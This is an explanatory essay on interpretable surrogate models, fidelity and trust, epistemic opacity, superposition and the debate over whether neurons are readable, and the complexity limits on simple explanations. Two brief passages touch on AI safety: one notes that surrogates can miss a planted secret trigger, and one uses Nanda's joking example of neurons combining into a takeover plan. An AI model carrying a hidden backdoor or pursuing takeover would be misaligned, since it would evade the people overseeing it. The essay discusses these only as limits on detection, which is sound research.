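# Interpretable surrogate models and the opacity of high-dimensional machine learning

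## Complex models, readable predictors and the question of trust

An interpretable surrogate model is a simple predictor, such as a short decision tree or a handful of weighted factors, that people fit to imitate a complex machine learning model and use as a guide to how that model works. Hospitals, banks and other institutions use machine learning models whose outputs are often accurate but whose workings nobody can follow, and the people who depend on those outputs want reasons to rely on them. Researchers disagree about whether a readable surrogate provides such reasons, as it seems to, and about what else could.

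### How a model learns from data

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For a hospital, the input might be a patient's age, breathing rate and medical history, and the output an estimate of the chance that the patient will die. The function contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of choosing them. A very simple model of the risk of dying from pneumonia could add up weighted findings:

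$$\text{score} = b + w_1 \cdot \text{age} + w_2 \cdot \text{breathing rate} + w_3 \cdot \text{asthma}$$

A fixed formula then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this model logistic regression, and here it has four parameters: $b$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$.

The parameters start at arbitrary values, so the first predictions are poor. A training program runs the model on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows and computes an error that grows as the predictions move away from those outcomes. For each parameter, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and it then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

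$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all parameters, $L(\theta)$ is the average error, $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the error with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this step many times. The procedure does not require a parameter to have a meaning a doctor would recognise, and it works the same way for four parameters or several billion.

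Developers then test the model on patients they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of those patients whose outcomes the model predicted correctly. For models that output a risk score, researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

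### A five-line rule and a network of billions

Doctors already use a very small predictor for pneumonia. In its current guideline, NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, tells hospital clinicians to assess adults with the CURB65 score, which gives one point for each of five findings:

- confusion
- blood urea nitrogen above 7 mmol per litre
- 30 or more breaths a minute
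- systolic blood pressure below 90, or diastolic pressure of 60 or less
- age 65 or over

A score of 0 or 1 means a risk of death below 3%, a score of 2 means 3% to 15%, and anything higher means more than 15%. A confused 70-year-old who breathes 32 times a minute and has normal urea and blood pressure scores 3, and at that level NICE advises clinicians to consider inpatient care. The same patient would score 2 at 28 breaths a minute. The sum is simple enough to do at the bedside, and it is easy to see what it omits, such as asthma and pregnancy. NICE tells clinicians to use their own judgement together with the score, and it mentions other illnesses and pregnancy as factors that can affect it.

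CURB65 is an interpretable predictor, meaning it is small and plain enough that a person can work out its output by reading it. By contrast, the networks in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), which estimate disease risk from patient records, have up to 2.4 billion parameters. Reading out the largest network's parameters at one a second, without sleeping, would take a person about 76 years, and they would still not know what the parameters do together. On American records, this network did predict lung cancer better than two standard methods that combine many decision trees, with an AUC of 0.914 against 0.873 and 0.705. Large models are also used in finance. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 1 billion parameters that the bank Revolut built for tasks such as credit scoring, and *Antom 3-in-1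 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment-risk model with about 7 billion. Han, Jiang and colleagues report that their model cut the loss rate on Ant International's payment platform by 38% relative to the existing model in a four-month trial.

A complex model is a learned predictor whose computation is too large for a person to follow. People often call it a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a black box may be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that a company keeps secret. Publishing the function would end the secrecy but do little about the complexity, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

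The most cited case in this debate also concerns pneumonia. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a mid-1990s project that compared learning methods for deciding which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers nevertheless judged them too risky to use on patients.

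The researchers decided against the neural networks because of a rule found by a different model. This model, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to who could safely go home. The researchers concluded that the networks had surely learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they could not tell how many other such patterns the networks contained, so they used logistic regression, where a person can find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

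### Three uses for a readable predictor

People put interpretable predictors to three different uses, and evidence in favour of one is often no evidence for the others.

One use is to explain. The developer keeps the complex model in service and fits a surrogate beside it, a simpler predictor that imitates the complex model's outputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as

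$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $h$ is the complex model, $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of readable predictors (all short decision trees, say), $L(g,h)$ is small when the candidate $g$ closely matches $h$, and $R(g)$ grows as the candidate gets longer or more intricate. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate: a large value gives a shorter surrogate that may imitate less well. A global surrogate covers all inputs, as when researchers extract a decision tree from a whole network. A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one input, as in the widely used method LIME.

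A readable predictor can also replace the complex model. The developer fits it to the real outcomes and uses it in the complex model's place, as with the logistic regression in the pneumonia project. Rudin argues that this should be the normal practice for high-stakes decisions. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019) describes how one team acted on the same idea in a 2018 competition. The task was to build a black box and explain it, but the team submitted a fully interpretable model instead.

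The 1990s rule system fits neither description neatly. Its developers trained it on patient data, so it was not imitating the networks, and the project did not adopt it. It revealed a problem in the data, and the researchers inferred that the networks might have learned it too.

The last use of a surrogate is to replace an internal part of a model. A neural network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer transforms. Researchers can train a more readable substitute for a single layer, swap it in, and check whether the network still gives the same outputs. Others translate an activation into an English description and test the description by having a second model rebuild the activation from it. These methods are meant to explain the steps between input and output, which a surrogate for the whole model need not reproduce.

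### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate can be right about the world or right about the model it imitates. Fidelity measures the second. For a surrogate $g$, a complex model $h$ and a stated set $S$ of $n$ inputs, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(g,h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x) = h(x)\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ. Accuracy is calculated the same way, with the true outcome in place of $h(x)$. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists studies dating back to 1995 that scored surrogates against the complex model's outputs. When the outputs are numbers instead of categories, researchers use a measure such as the average squared difference.

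The two measures can give different results, as in this example with ten invented patients. A 1 in the top line means the patient died, and a 1 in any other line means the predictor gave a warning of death.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
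| Surrogate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The complex model is wrong about patients 3 and 4 out of ten, so its accuracy is 80%. The surrogate differs from it only on patient 2, so its fidelity is 90%, but its accuracy is 70%. A predictor that got all ten patients right would have a fidelity of 80%, because fidelity measures agreement with the complex model, including its errors.

A surrogate's fidelity to a model limits how far their accuracies can differ. Wherever the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. With a fidelity of 90% and a model accuracy of 80%, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between 70% and 90%. Within this limit, a surrogate can still be less accurate than its model. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted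 the data less well than the network did, and in some cases less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

A fidelity figure also depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. In the data that Caruana and colleagues analysed, about 11% of patients died. If a complex model flagged 11% of patients as high risk, a "surrogate" that labelled every patient low risk would have a fidelity of 89% but miss every patient the model had flagged. Some researchers therefore compute fidelity separately for each category of output.

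### Trust, and what would justify it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, and a model is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) criticizes how often people treat the two words as synonyms. The distinction matters here because a readable predictor can change one without changing the other. A clear, plausible decision tree might persuade doctors to rely on a network that it describes badly, or a hospital might refuse a network that would have served its patients well. Trust is justified when the person's reasons for relying on the model are good evidence that it is trustworthy.

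Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports the argument that AI systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so the concept of trust does not apply to them. It also reports replies that adapt existing theories of trust. Using "trust" in the thin sense of willingness to rely on something avoids most of this dispute, since people also rely on bridges and thermometers.

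A readable predictor is necessary for some purpose if nobody could justify trusting the complex model for that purpose without one. It is sufficient if having one of a stated fidelity justifies that trust without further testing or other evidence. Neither claim implies the other, because a necessary predictor might not be enough without other evidence, and a sufficient one might be replaceable by other evidence.

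Both claims have defenders and critics. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) comes close to asserting necessity, since it makes explainability a precondition of trustworthiness and interpretability a requirement of explainability. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) challenges that view. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that explanation can fail even when the explainer has complete knowledge, communicates perfectly and shares the listener's interests. This would show that an explanation is sometimes unattainable, but not that relying on a model without one is justified. Rudin disputes sufficiency, objecting that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong a tenth of the time, and that a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

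The answers may also depend on what the trust is for. A doctor who relies on a prediction about one patient mostly needs to know that the model is right often enough about similar patients, and a record of tests might show that. But a readable rule, unlike a score alone, also lets the doctor see which facts went into the prediction and which still need to be weighed.

The pneumonia project shows that a readable model can reveal some errors and miss others. In a later abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana reports that the data contained similar misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and he believes that the neural network had learned those as well. The 1990s rule system had no rules about either condition, so nobody noticed the patterns until researchers fitted a newer kind of readable model to the data.

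People affected by a model's decision need an explanation if they are to contest it. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, notes that consumer-lending regulations require lenders to send adverse action notices, and that lenders who use AI models need explanations to comply. A refused applicant wants to know what counted against her so that she can dispute it or change it. A surrogate with high fidelity may not be enough for this. Rudin observes that a surrogate can match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different features, in which case the applicant would dispute the wrong fact. She needs something closer to mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the complex model.

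Scientists may want to learn about a subject from a model of it. Rudin separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and the asthma rule shows why. The rule described the hospital records correctly, but a biologist who concluded from it that asthma protects the lungs would have been wrong.

Averages help least with the last purpose, ruling out rare dangerous behaviour. The pneumonia test set held 4,352 patients. If a model made a lethal mistake on a kind of patient that made up one in 10,000, a random test set of that size would contain no such patient about 65% of the time. The mistake would then affect neither the model's measured accuracy nor a surrogate's measured fidelity. A readable predictor would help only if it also reproduced the model's behaviour on patients outside the test set.

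## Why optimisation in many dimensions defeats human reading

The researchers on the pneumonia project had trained their neural networks themselves and could print every parameter, but they could not list the patterns the networks had learned. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* explains how someone can have complete access to a model and still not understand it. It distinguishes three kinds of opacity in algorithms that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores.

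Machine learning can be opaque for three reasons. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state hides its algorithm. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read computer code. The third is a mismatch between the way people reason and the way machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions, which are numbers that can vary, such as input features or parameters. Publishing the code ends the secrecy, and a programmer can explain the code to people who cannot read it, but neither step removes the mismatch.

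### A handwritten digit and a scam email

Burrell illustrates the mismatch with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A network of this kind might receive images of 20 by 20 pixels and have 25 units in a middle layer and ten outputs, one for each digit. Each middle unit multiplies each of the 400 brightness values by its own weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Each output does the same with the 25 values from the middle layer. The weights and constants add up to 10,285 parameters. The code that trains and runs such a network is short, and a student can follow every line of it. But training doesn't change the code, so everything the network has learned about digits is in the parameters.

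A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would probably mention two loops, one above the other. Burrell points out that the network does not divide the job into subtasks such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval. If the weights of one middle unit are drawn as a picture, they are likely to look like blotches of light and dark with no obvious meaning.

Her other example, a spam filter, looks easier to understand because its inputs are words. The filter ignores word order and checks which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in an email. It adds up a learned weight for each and blocks the email if the total is high enough. Burrell considers how it handles a "Nigerian 419" scam, in which a stranger promises the reader a fortune in return for some help. A human recognises the story and the trick behind it, but the filter only adds up weights, and an ordinary word such as "our" can carry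 as much weight as "click" or "guarantee".

The spam filter is a weighted sum, like the logistic regression that the pneumonia researchers chose because they could read it. A person can still read each of the filter's weights, but there are many more of them, and their total does not correspond to any reason a person would give for distrusting the email.

### How training produces a model that nobody can read

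Training selects parameters for low error, and selects for legibility only if the developer adds a term for it to the objective. Without that term, the objective does not favour a legible set of parameters over a tangled one with the same error.

Low error usually comes from combining a great deal of weak evidence. Suppose an email contains 1,001 independent clues, each of which points to the right answer 55% of the time, and the filter goes with the majority. For $n$ clues, the chance that it is right is

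$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} \, 0.55^{k} \, 0.45^{\,n-k}$$

With one clue this is 55%, with seven about 61%, with 101 about 84%, and with all 1,001 more than 99.9%. Real clues overlap, so the gain in practice is smaller, but a model trained only to reduce its error will still tend to use as many of them as it can. Removing any one clue would then almost never change the result, so the question of which word got the email blocked has no good answer.

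Features also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A dark pixel in the middle of an image says very little about the digit until the surrounding pixels are known. With 1,000 features, the number of pairs that could interact is

$$\binom{1000}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

and the number of possible triples is 166,167,000. A model may use only a small fraction of these, but a reader who does not know which ones has to consider them all.

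People can keep only a few things in mind at once, about four according to a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. Pen and paper help with a long list of separate weights, because a reader can take them one at a time, but they help much less with an interaction among 20 features, where the effect of each depends on the other 19.

Size does not fully explain why large networks are hard to read, since engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code. They can do this because other engineers divided the program into parts and gave each part a name and a purpose, so a reader can rely on the name and skip the contents. Training does not name the parts of a network, and researchers are actively debating whether large networks have parts that could usefully be named.

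### What a person would have to know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity, which he developed for computer simulations. A process is opaque to an agent $X$ at a time $t$ if $X$ does not know, at $t$, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that matter to justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque to $X$ if $X$, by its nature, cannot know them all.

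Both definitions are relative to an agent. A process can be opaque to a patient but not to her doctor, or to all humans but not to some other kind of mind. Ordinary opacity also depends on time, so it can end, as it did when researchers noticed the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia data.

Whether a network is essentially opaque depends on which of its details are relevant. Nobody could learn all 2.4 billion parameters of the largest health-record network, so if every parameter is relevant, the network is essentially opaque to any human. But a much shorter description may contain everything relevant, just as a person can understand a thermometer without knowing the position of every molecule of mercury. There are formal limits on how far a model can be simplified without changing what it does. Computational reliabilists deny that users need to know the steps at all if the process is reliable.

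Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, distinguishes three levels of transparency in computer systems. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. A person can have one kind without the others. Publishing the digit network's code gives a programmer structural transparency for the training procedure, but no grasp of the overall method by which the trained network tells a 3 from an 8. Someone who did grasp that method could still miss a corrupted image or a hardware fault that spoiled one run. Creel's distinctions let us identify which knowledge is missing, rather than only that some is missing, as under Humphreys's definition.

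Florian Boge contrasts deep learning with older kinds of computing by separating opacity about *how* a system arrives at its results from opacity about *what* it has learned from the data. A large climate simulation is opaque in the first sense, because nobody can follow all of its steps. But its developers wrote the physics into it and know that one variable stands for temperature and another for pressure. A deep neural network can be opaque in both senses, because its developers may not know what the quantities inside it stand for. The pneumonia researchers' difficulty was opacity about what their networks had learned.

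### Superposition: more features than neurons

If "what" opacity is unfinished work, researchers might eventually read a network directly and have less need for a separate surrogate. If the opacity is inherent, a simplified surrogate may be the best a person can get. Neurons, which each contribute one number to a layer's activation, are the obvious place to look for evidence. Reading a network would be easier if each neuron responded to one concept.

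Many appear not to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe how networks often pack unrelated concepts into a single neuron, a phenomenon that researchers call polysemanticity. Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the original:

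$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $W$ compresses it, $W^{\top}$ expands it again, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

A network that has to pass five features, A to E, through only two numbers can give each feature its own direction in a plane, 72 degrees from the next, like the corners of a regular pentagon. When only A is present, its neighbours B and E also receive a weak signal. The network's constants can be set to cancel this signal exactly, so that the output contains only A. Errors appear when two features are present together. If A and C both have the value 1, their signals partly cancel, and the same network outputs zero for both of them and 0.45 for B, which is absent.

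This mistake is bad but may be rare. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in 1,000. Training therefore reduces the error by storing all five features, even though they occasionally collide. But the result is hard to read, because each of the two numbers in the middle responds to at least four of the five features. A researcher who watches one of these numbers sees what looks like an arbitrary mixture.

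The toy model proves that superposition can arise from ordinary training when features are rare. It does not establish how much superposition there is in a large language model, although researchers have found apparent cases in such models, alongside neurons that respond to one thing. Many of these researchers stopped trying to interpret single neurons and began to look for meaning in combinations. In an example from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat" and neurons 1 and 3 "chair". The same essay reports that by 2024 and 2025 different teams were getting different maps of the same model.

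### Cammarata's argument that neurons are already readable

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped persuade the field that neurons mix concepts. In the essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata now argues that he and others misread the main evidence, and that most neurons have one central concept.

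His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a textbook case of mixing, but he now says that it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This supports his account better than a new label alone would, because "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table and "cats and cars" does not. The new label may still be incomplete. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

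Cammarata proposes that the neurons that still look mixed develop through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones. One language neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would conclude that the network had grouped unrelated things together. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses, and when Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. He thinks neurons often look polysemantic because the observer has not yet found the right description.

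He also gives figures for whole models:

| Model | Date of the work | What he counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | random sample of 500 neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | neuron poles | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The Qwen3-32B figure is an estimate from preliminary audits, and it counts poles rather than neurons. A neuron's output can move in two directions, and each direction is a pole. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean that about 81% of neurons had one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could differ. As thezvi notes, the field has not gone from 1.7% to 90% on a like-for-like measure. The two GPT-2 XL rows are closer to a fair comparison. With a random sample of 500, the 70% figure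 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a change in what counts as an interpreted neuron is a more serious concern than sampling error.

### Objections to reading a network neuron by neuron

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. But he says the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

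The disagreement is partly about how to count. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the texts that activate a neuron strongly and treats them as a mixture of $K$ groups, one for each distinct concept:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{D}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{D}_K\}$$

It then looks for a separate English description of each group. A clean neuron has $K = 1$, but the value of $K$ depends on how broad a concept may be. "Cat faces" and "car fronts" are two concepts, but the single concept "V shapes" could cover both. With broad enough concepts every neuron is clean, so the claim is meaningful only if the label also predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron. Cammarata's pool table passes such a test. A percentage for a whole model requires the same test on thousands of neurons, with a pass mark set in advance. The technical paper that is supposed to accompany the essay had not appeared when these reports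 came out.

Other findings fit the one-concept picture less well. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, which describes its results as highly experimental, finds that most neurons of this type in the small language model Gemma-2-2B are polysemantic, and that looking at their activations is usually uninformative. The difference might come from the tools or from the size of the model, since Cammarata says bigger models learn narrower neurons. Haider (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ties concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. Intervening on a range disturbed other concepts less than switching the neuron off did. If that holds generally, a label based on a neuron's strongest responses could be correct and still omit what the neuron does at lower levels. Cammarata allows for some use of low-level activations but treats it as secondary.

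Some of the meaning may lie in patterns across many neurons rather than in individual ones. Goodfire's earlier *the world inside neural networks* describes days of the week and months of the year as loops in the space of activations, and the years of history as a smooth curve. A loop is a relation among many activations, so a list of what each neuron responds to would not show it directly. More generally, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether even a very large catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

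Nanda's other objection is that neurons can act in combination. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The arithmetic is the same as for the 1,000 features. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs. Labelling every neuron would greatly reduce Boge's "what" opacity, but it would not provide Creel's functional transparency, which requires knowing how the labelled parts work together. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron a researcher explains limits what its neighbours could mean. He suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that conclusion highly speculative.

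### Essential opacity or unfinished work

Senior researchers have been pessimistic about this for years. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, as saying in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not think anyone would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, a pioneer of interpretability research, as saying that a large part of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Neither remark is a proof, and Cammarata's examples count against the strongest version of this pessimism, because at least some neurons that experts took for arbitrary mixtures turned out to follow a pattern a person can state in a few words.

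Cammarata worked through GPT-2 XL with the help of modern AI tools, so this work does not show that the whole network is open to human reading. In Humphreys's terms, the agent $X$ who comes to know the relevant elements may be a person together with another complex model. No one person reads hundreds of thousands of descriptions and holds them in mind, so the person has to take most of them on trust and needs some reason to think that the model that wrote them is reliable.

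The most defensible position at present is that the opacity of parts of these networks largely reflects unfinished research, while the opacity of a whole network to an unaided human is probably essential, unless most of its detail proves irrelevant. For anyone who has to decide soon whether to rely on a model, this difference matters less than it seems. West and Horvitz warned in June 2026 that understanding of AI lags behind its capability. Humphreys's definition of opacity rightly includes a time, because a hospital that installs a network this year has to justify relying on it with what people know this year.

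## What a simpler model must leave out, and whether that matters

A network of 2.4 billion parameters would be much less opaque if most of its detail were irrelevant and a page of text could describe everything it does. Whether a page would be enough depends on how far the network's behaviour can be compressed, and mathematicians have a measure of compressibility.

### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, or its description length, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a million symbols, but a one-line program can print it. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to store more or less the whole record.

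The same measure applies to models. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function $f$ that gives an output for every input, and defines its complexity as

$$K(f) = \min \{\, |p| : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } f(x) \text{ for every input } x \,\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. The value depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. A program written for one language will run in another if someone adds a translator, and the translator has the same length whatever the program.

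A model can have a much shorter description than its size suggests. Vidal and Ferry review methods that compress a model without altering its behaviour, so the size of a network's parameter file is only an upper limit on its description length. No general procedure can compute the exact length.

A surrogate $g$ with a shorter description than the model $f$ must disagree with it on at least one input. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$, which has length $K(g)$, would also compute $f$. The shortest program for $f$ could then be no longer than $K(g)$, so $K(f) \le K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption that $g$ has the shorter description. Rao calls this the Complexity Gap Theorem.

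Nobody can compute $K(f)$ for a real network, so nobody can check directly that a particular surrogate is shorter. But if a tiny decision tree matched a huge network on every possible input, this would prove that the network computes a simple function despite its size.

### How much disagreement the proof guarantees

The proof guarantees only that the surrogate and the model disagree on at least one input. For example, a model might take strings of 100 bits and follow a short decision tree on all of them except one randomly chosen string, where it behaves differently. Any description of the model has to include that string, so it is about 100 bits longer than a description of the tree. As a surrogate, the tree is wrong on one input in $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Most users could use the tree in place of the model, but it would not help someone checking whether a developer had planted a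 secret trigger, because it leaves out the string that changes the model's behavior.

The other extreme is a model with no pattern. Suppose a coin toss decides the output for each of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits. Any one surrogate, fixed in advance, will match about half of the outputs, and its chance of matching three quarters of them is below 1 in $2^{184}$. There are fewer than $2^{151}$ programs of 150 bits or less, so the chance that any of them matches three quarters is below 1 in $2^{33}$, or about one in eight billion. Rao states a stronger result, in which the surrogate may be almost as long as the table of outputs, but this can't be right, because a surrogate that stored 90% of a large random table and guessed the rest would match about 95% of it.

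Real models lie between these extremes. For a model whose output changes smoothly, Rao builds a surrogate by dividing the input space into small cells and storing one value per cell. With ten divisions per feature, three features need 1,000 cells and 20 features need $10^{20}$. This method is often wasteful, since a weighted sum of 20 features needs only 21 numbers. Real data may also vary in far fewer dimensions than it has features. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lies close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the number of cells grows as the tenth power of the number of divisions per feature, not the thousandth.

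A local surrogate covers fewer cells, and it is never harder to find than a global one of the same accuracy, because any global surrogate also works locally. Rao makes the much stronger claim that the length of a local surrogate grows only with the logarithm of the size of its neighbourhood. But the proof does not count the bits needed to store the values in the cells, so it supports the claim only for neighbourhoods so small that the model barely changes within them.

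Rao also concludes that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible explanation error. The argument shows only that the error is above zero, and its lower limit on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a risk score with three decimal places, that is 0.001, however complex the model. A law that required a readable explanation with no error for every model would therefore be impossible to satisfy, but one that required 99% agreement on real loan applicants might be easy to satisfy for one model and impossible for another. This is a good reason to follow Rao's advice that such rules should state how much error they tolerate.

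### Readability depends on vocabulary

A standard surrogate can fail to approximate even a model that has a very short description. One example is a model that takes ten bits and outputs their parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd.

A decision tree tests one bit at a time, and its depth is the largest number of bits it tests for any input. If the depth is nine or less, at least one bit is untested on the path to each end point, or leaf. The inputs that reach a leaf therefore form pairs that differ only in an untested bit. One member of each pair has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, but the leaf gives both the same output. The tree is right about one input in every pair, so it agrees with the model on exactly 512 of the 1,024 inputs. Even with 512 leaves, a tree of this depth does no better than one that always outputs "yes". Only a tree that tests all ten bits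 on every path can match the model, and it needs 1,024 leaves.

A weighted sum does no better. A least-squares fit to all 1,024 inputs gives every bit a weight of zero. Someone who read these weights would conclude that no bit matters, although changing any single bit always changes the answer.

Yet one English sentence describes the model perfectly: it outputs "yes" when the number of ones is odd. The sentence is short because English has words for counting and for odd numbers, while the tree can only test single bits. A tree that could test whether the number of ones is odd would need only one test.

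Readability therefore depends on what the reader already understands as well as on size. CURB65 fits on five lines because clinicians know how to recognise confusion, and someone who had to define confusion for a computer would need many more. Similarly, Cammarata's "V shape" label replaced what had looked like an arbitrary list of cats and cars with one concept. A surrogate may have low fidelity because the model is irreducibly complicated, or only because the researcher built the surrogate from the wrong concepts.

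An explanation that is both interpretable and faithful may be hard to find even when one exists. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding one is typically NP-hard or worse, so no known method is fast in every case. A short description can also be useless to a reader. The training program, the data and the random starting values determine a network, and they may take up less space than its parameters, but nobody would understand the network by reading them.

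### Why general predictors must be long

Instead of explaining a complex model, a developer might hope to find a short predictor that is just as capable. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on this hope. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the start of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The theorem is that a predictor $p$ that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more:

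$$K(p) > n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $p$ or $n$.

For any predictor $p$, the proof constructs a sequence that $p$ always gets wrong. A second program runs $p$, outputs the opposite of the symbol $p$ guesses, and repeats this forever. This program is only $c$ bits longer than $p$, so if $p$ had a complexity of $n - c$ or less, the sequence would have a complexity of at most $n$. Then $p$ would have to learn the sequence, which it cannot do.

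The theorem concerns predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, and Legg shows that some of these sequences are easy to learn. A program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complicated its beginning. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th symbol, for all large enough $n$, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. It tries all programs up to a certain length. After 100 symbols, this means running about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each. So only sequences that nobody could compute in practice require a long predictor. Legg notes that similar results hold for measures of complexity that also count computing time.

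None of this rules out a short predictor for a narrow task. CURB65 estimates only the risk of death from pneumonia, and Rudin's proposal to use readable models for high-stakes decisions concerns similarly narrow tasks. The theorem gives more reason to doubt that a short, readable model could replace a general-purpose system such as a large language model.

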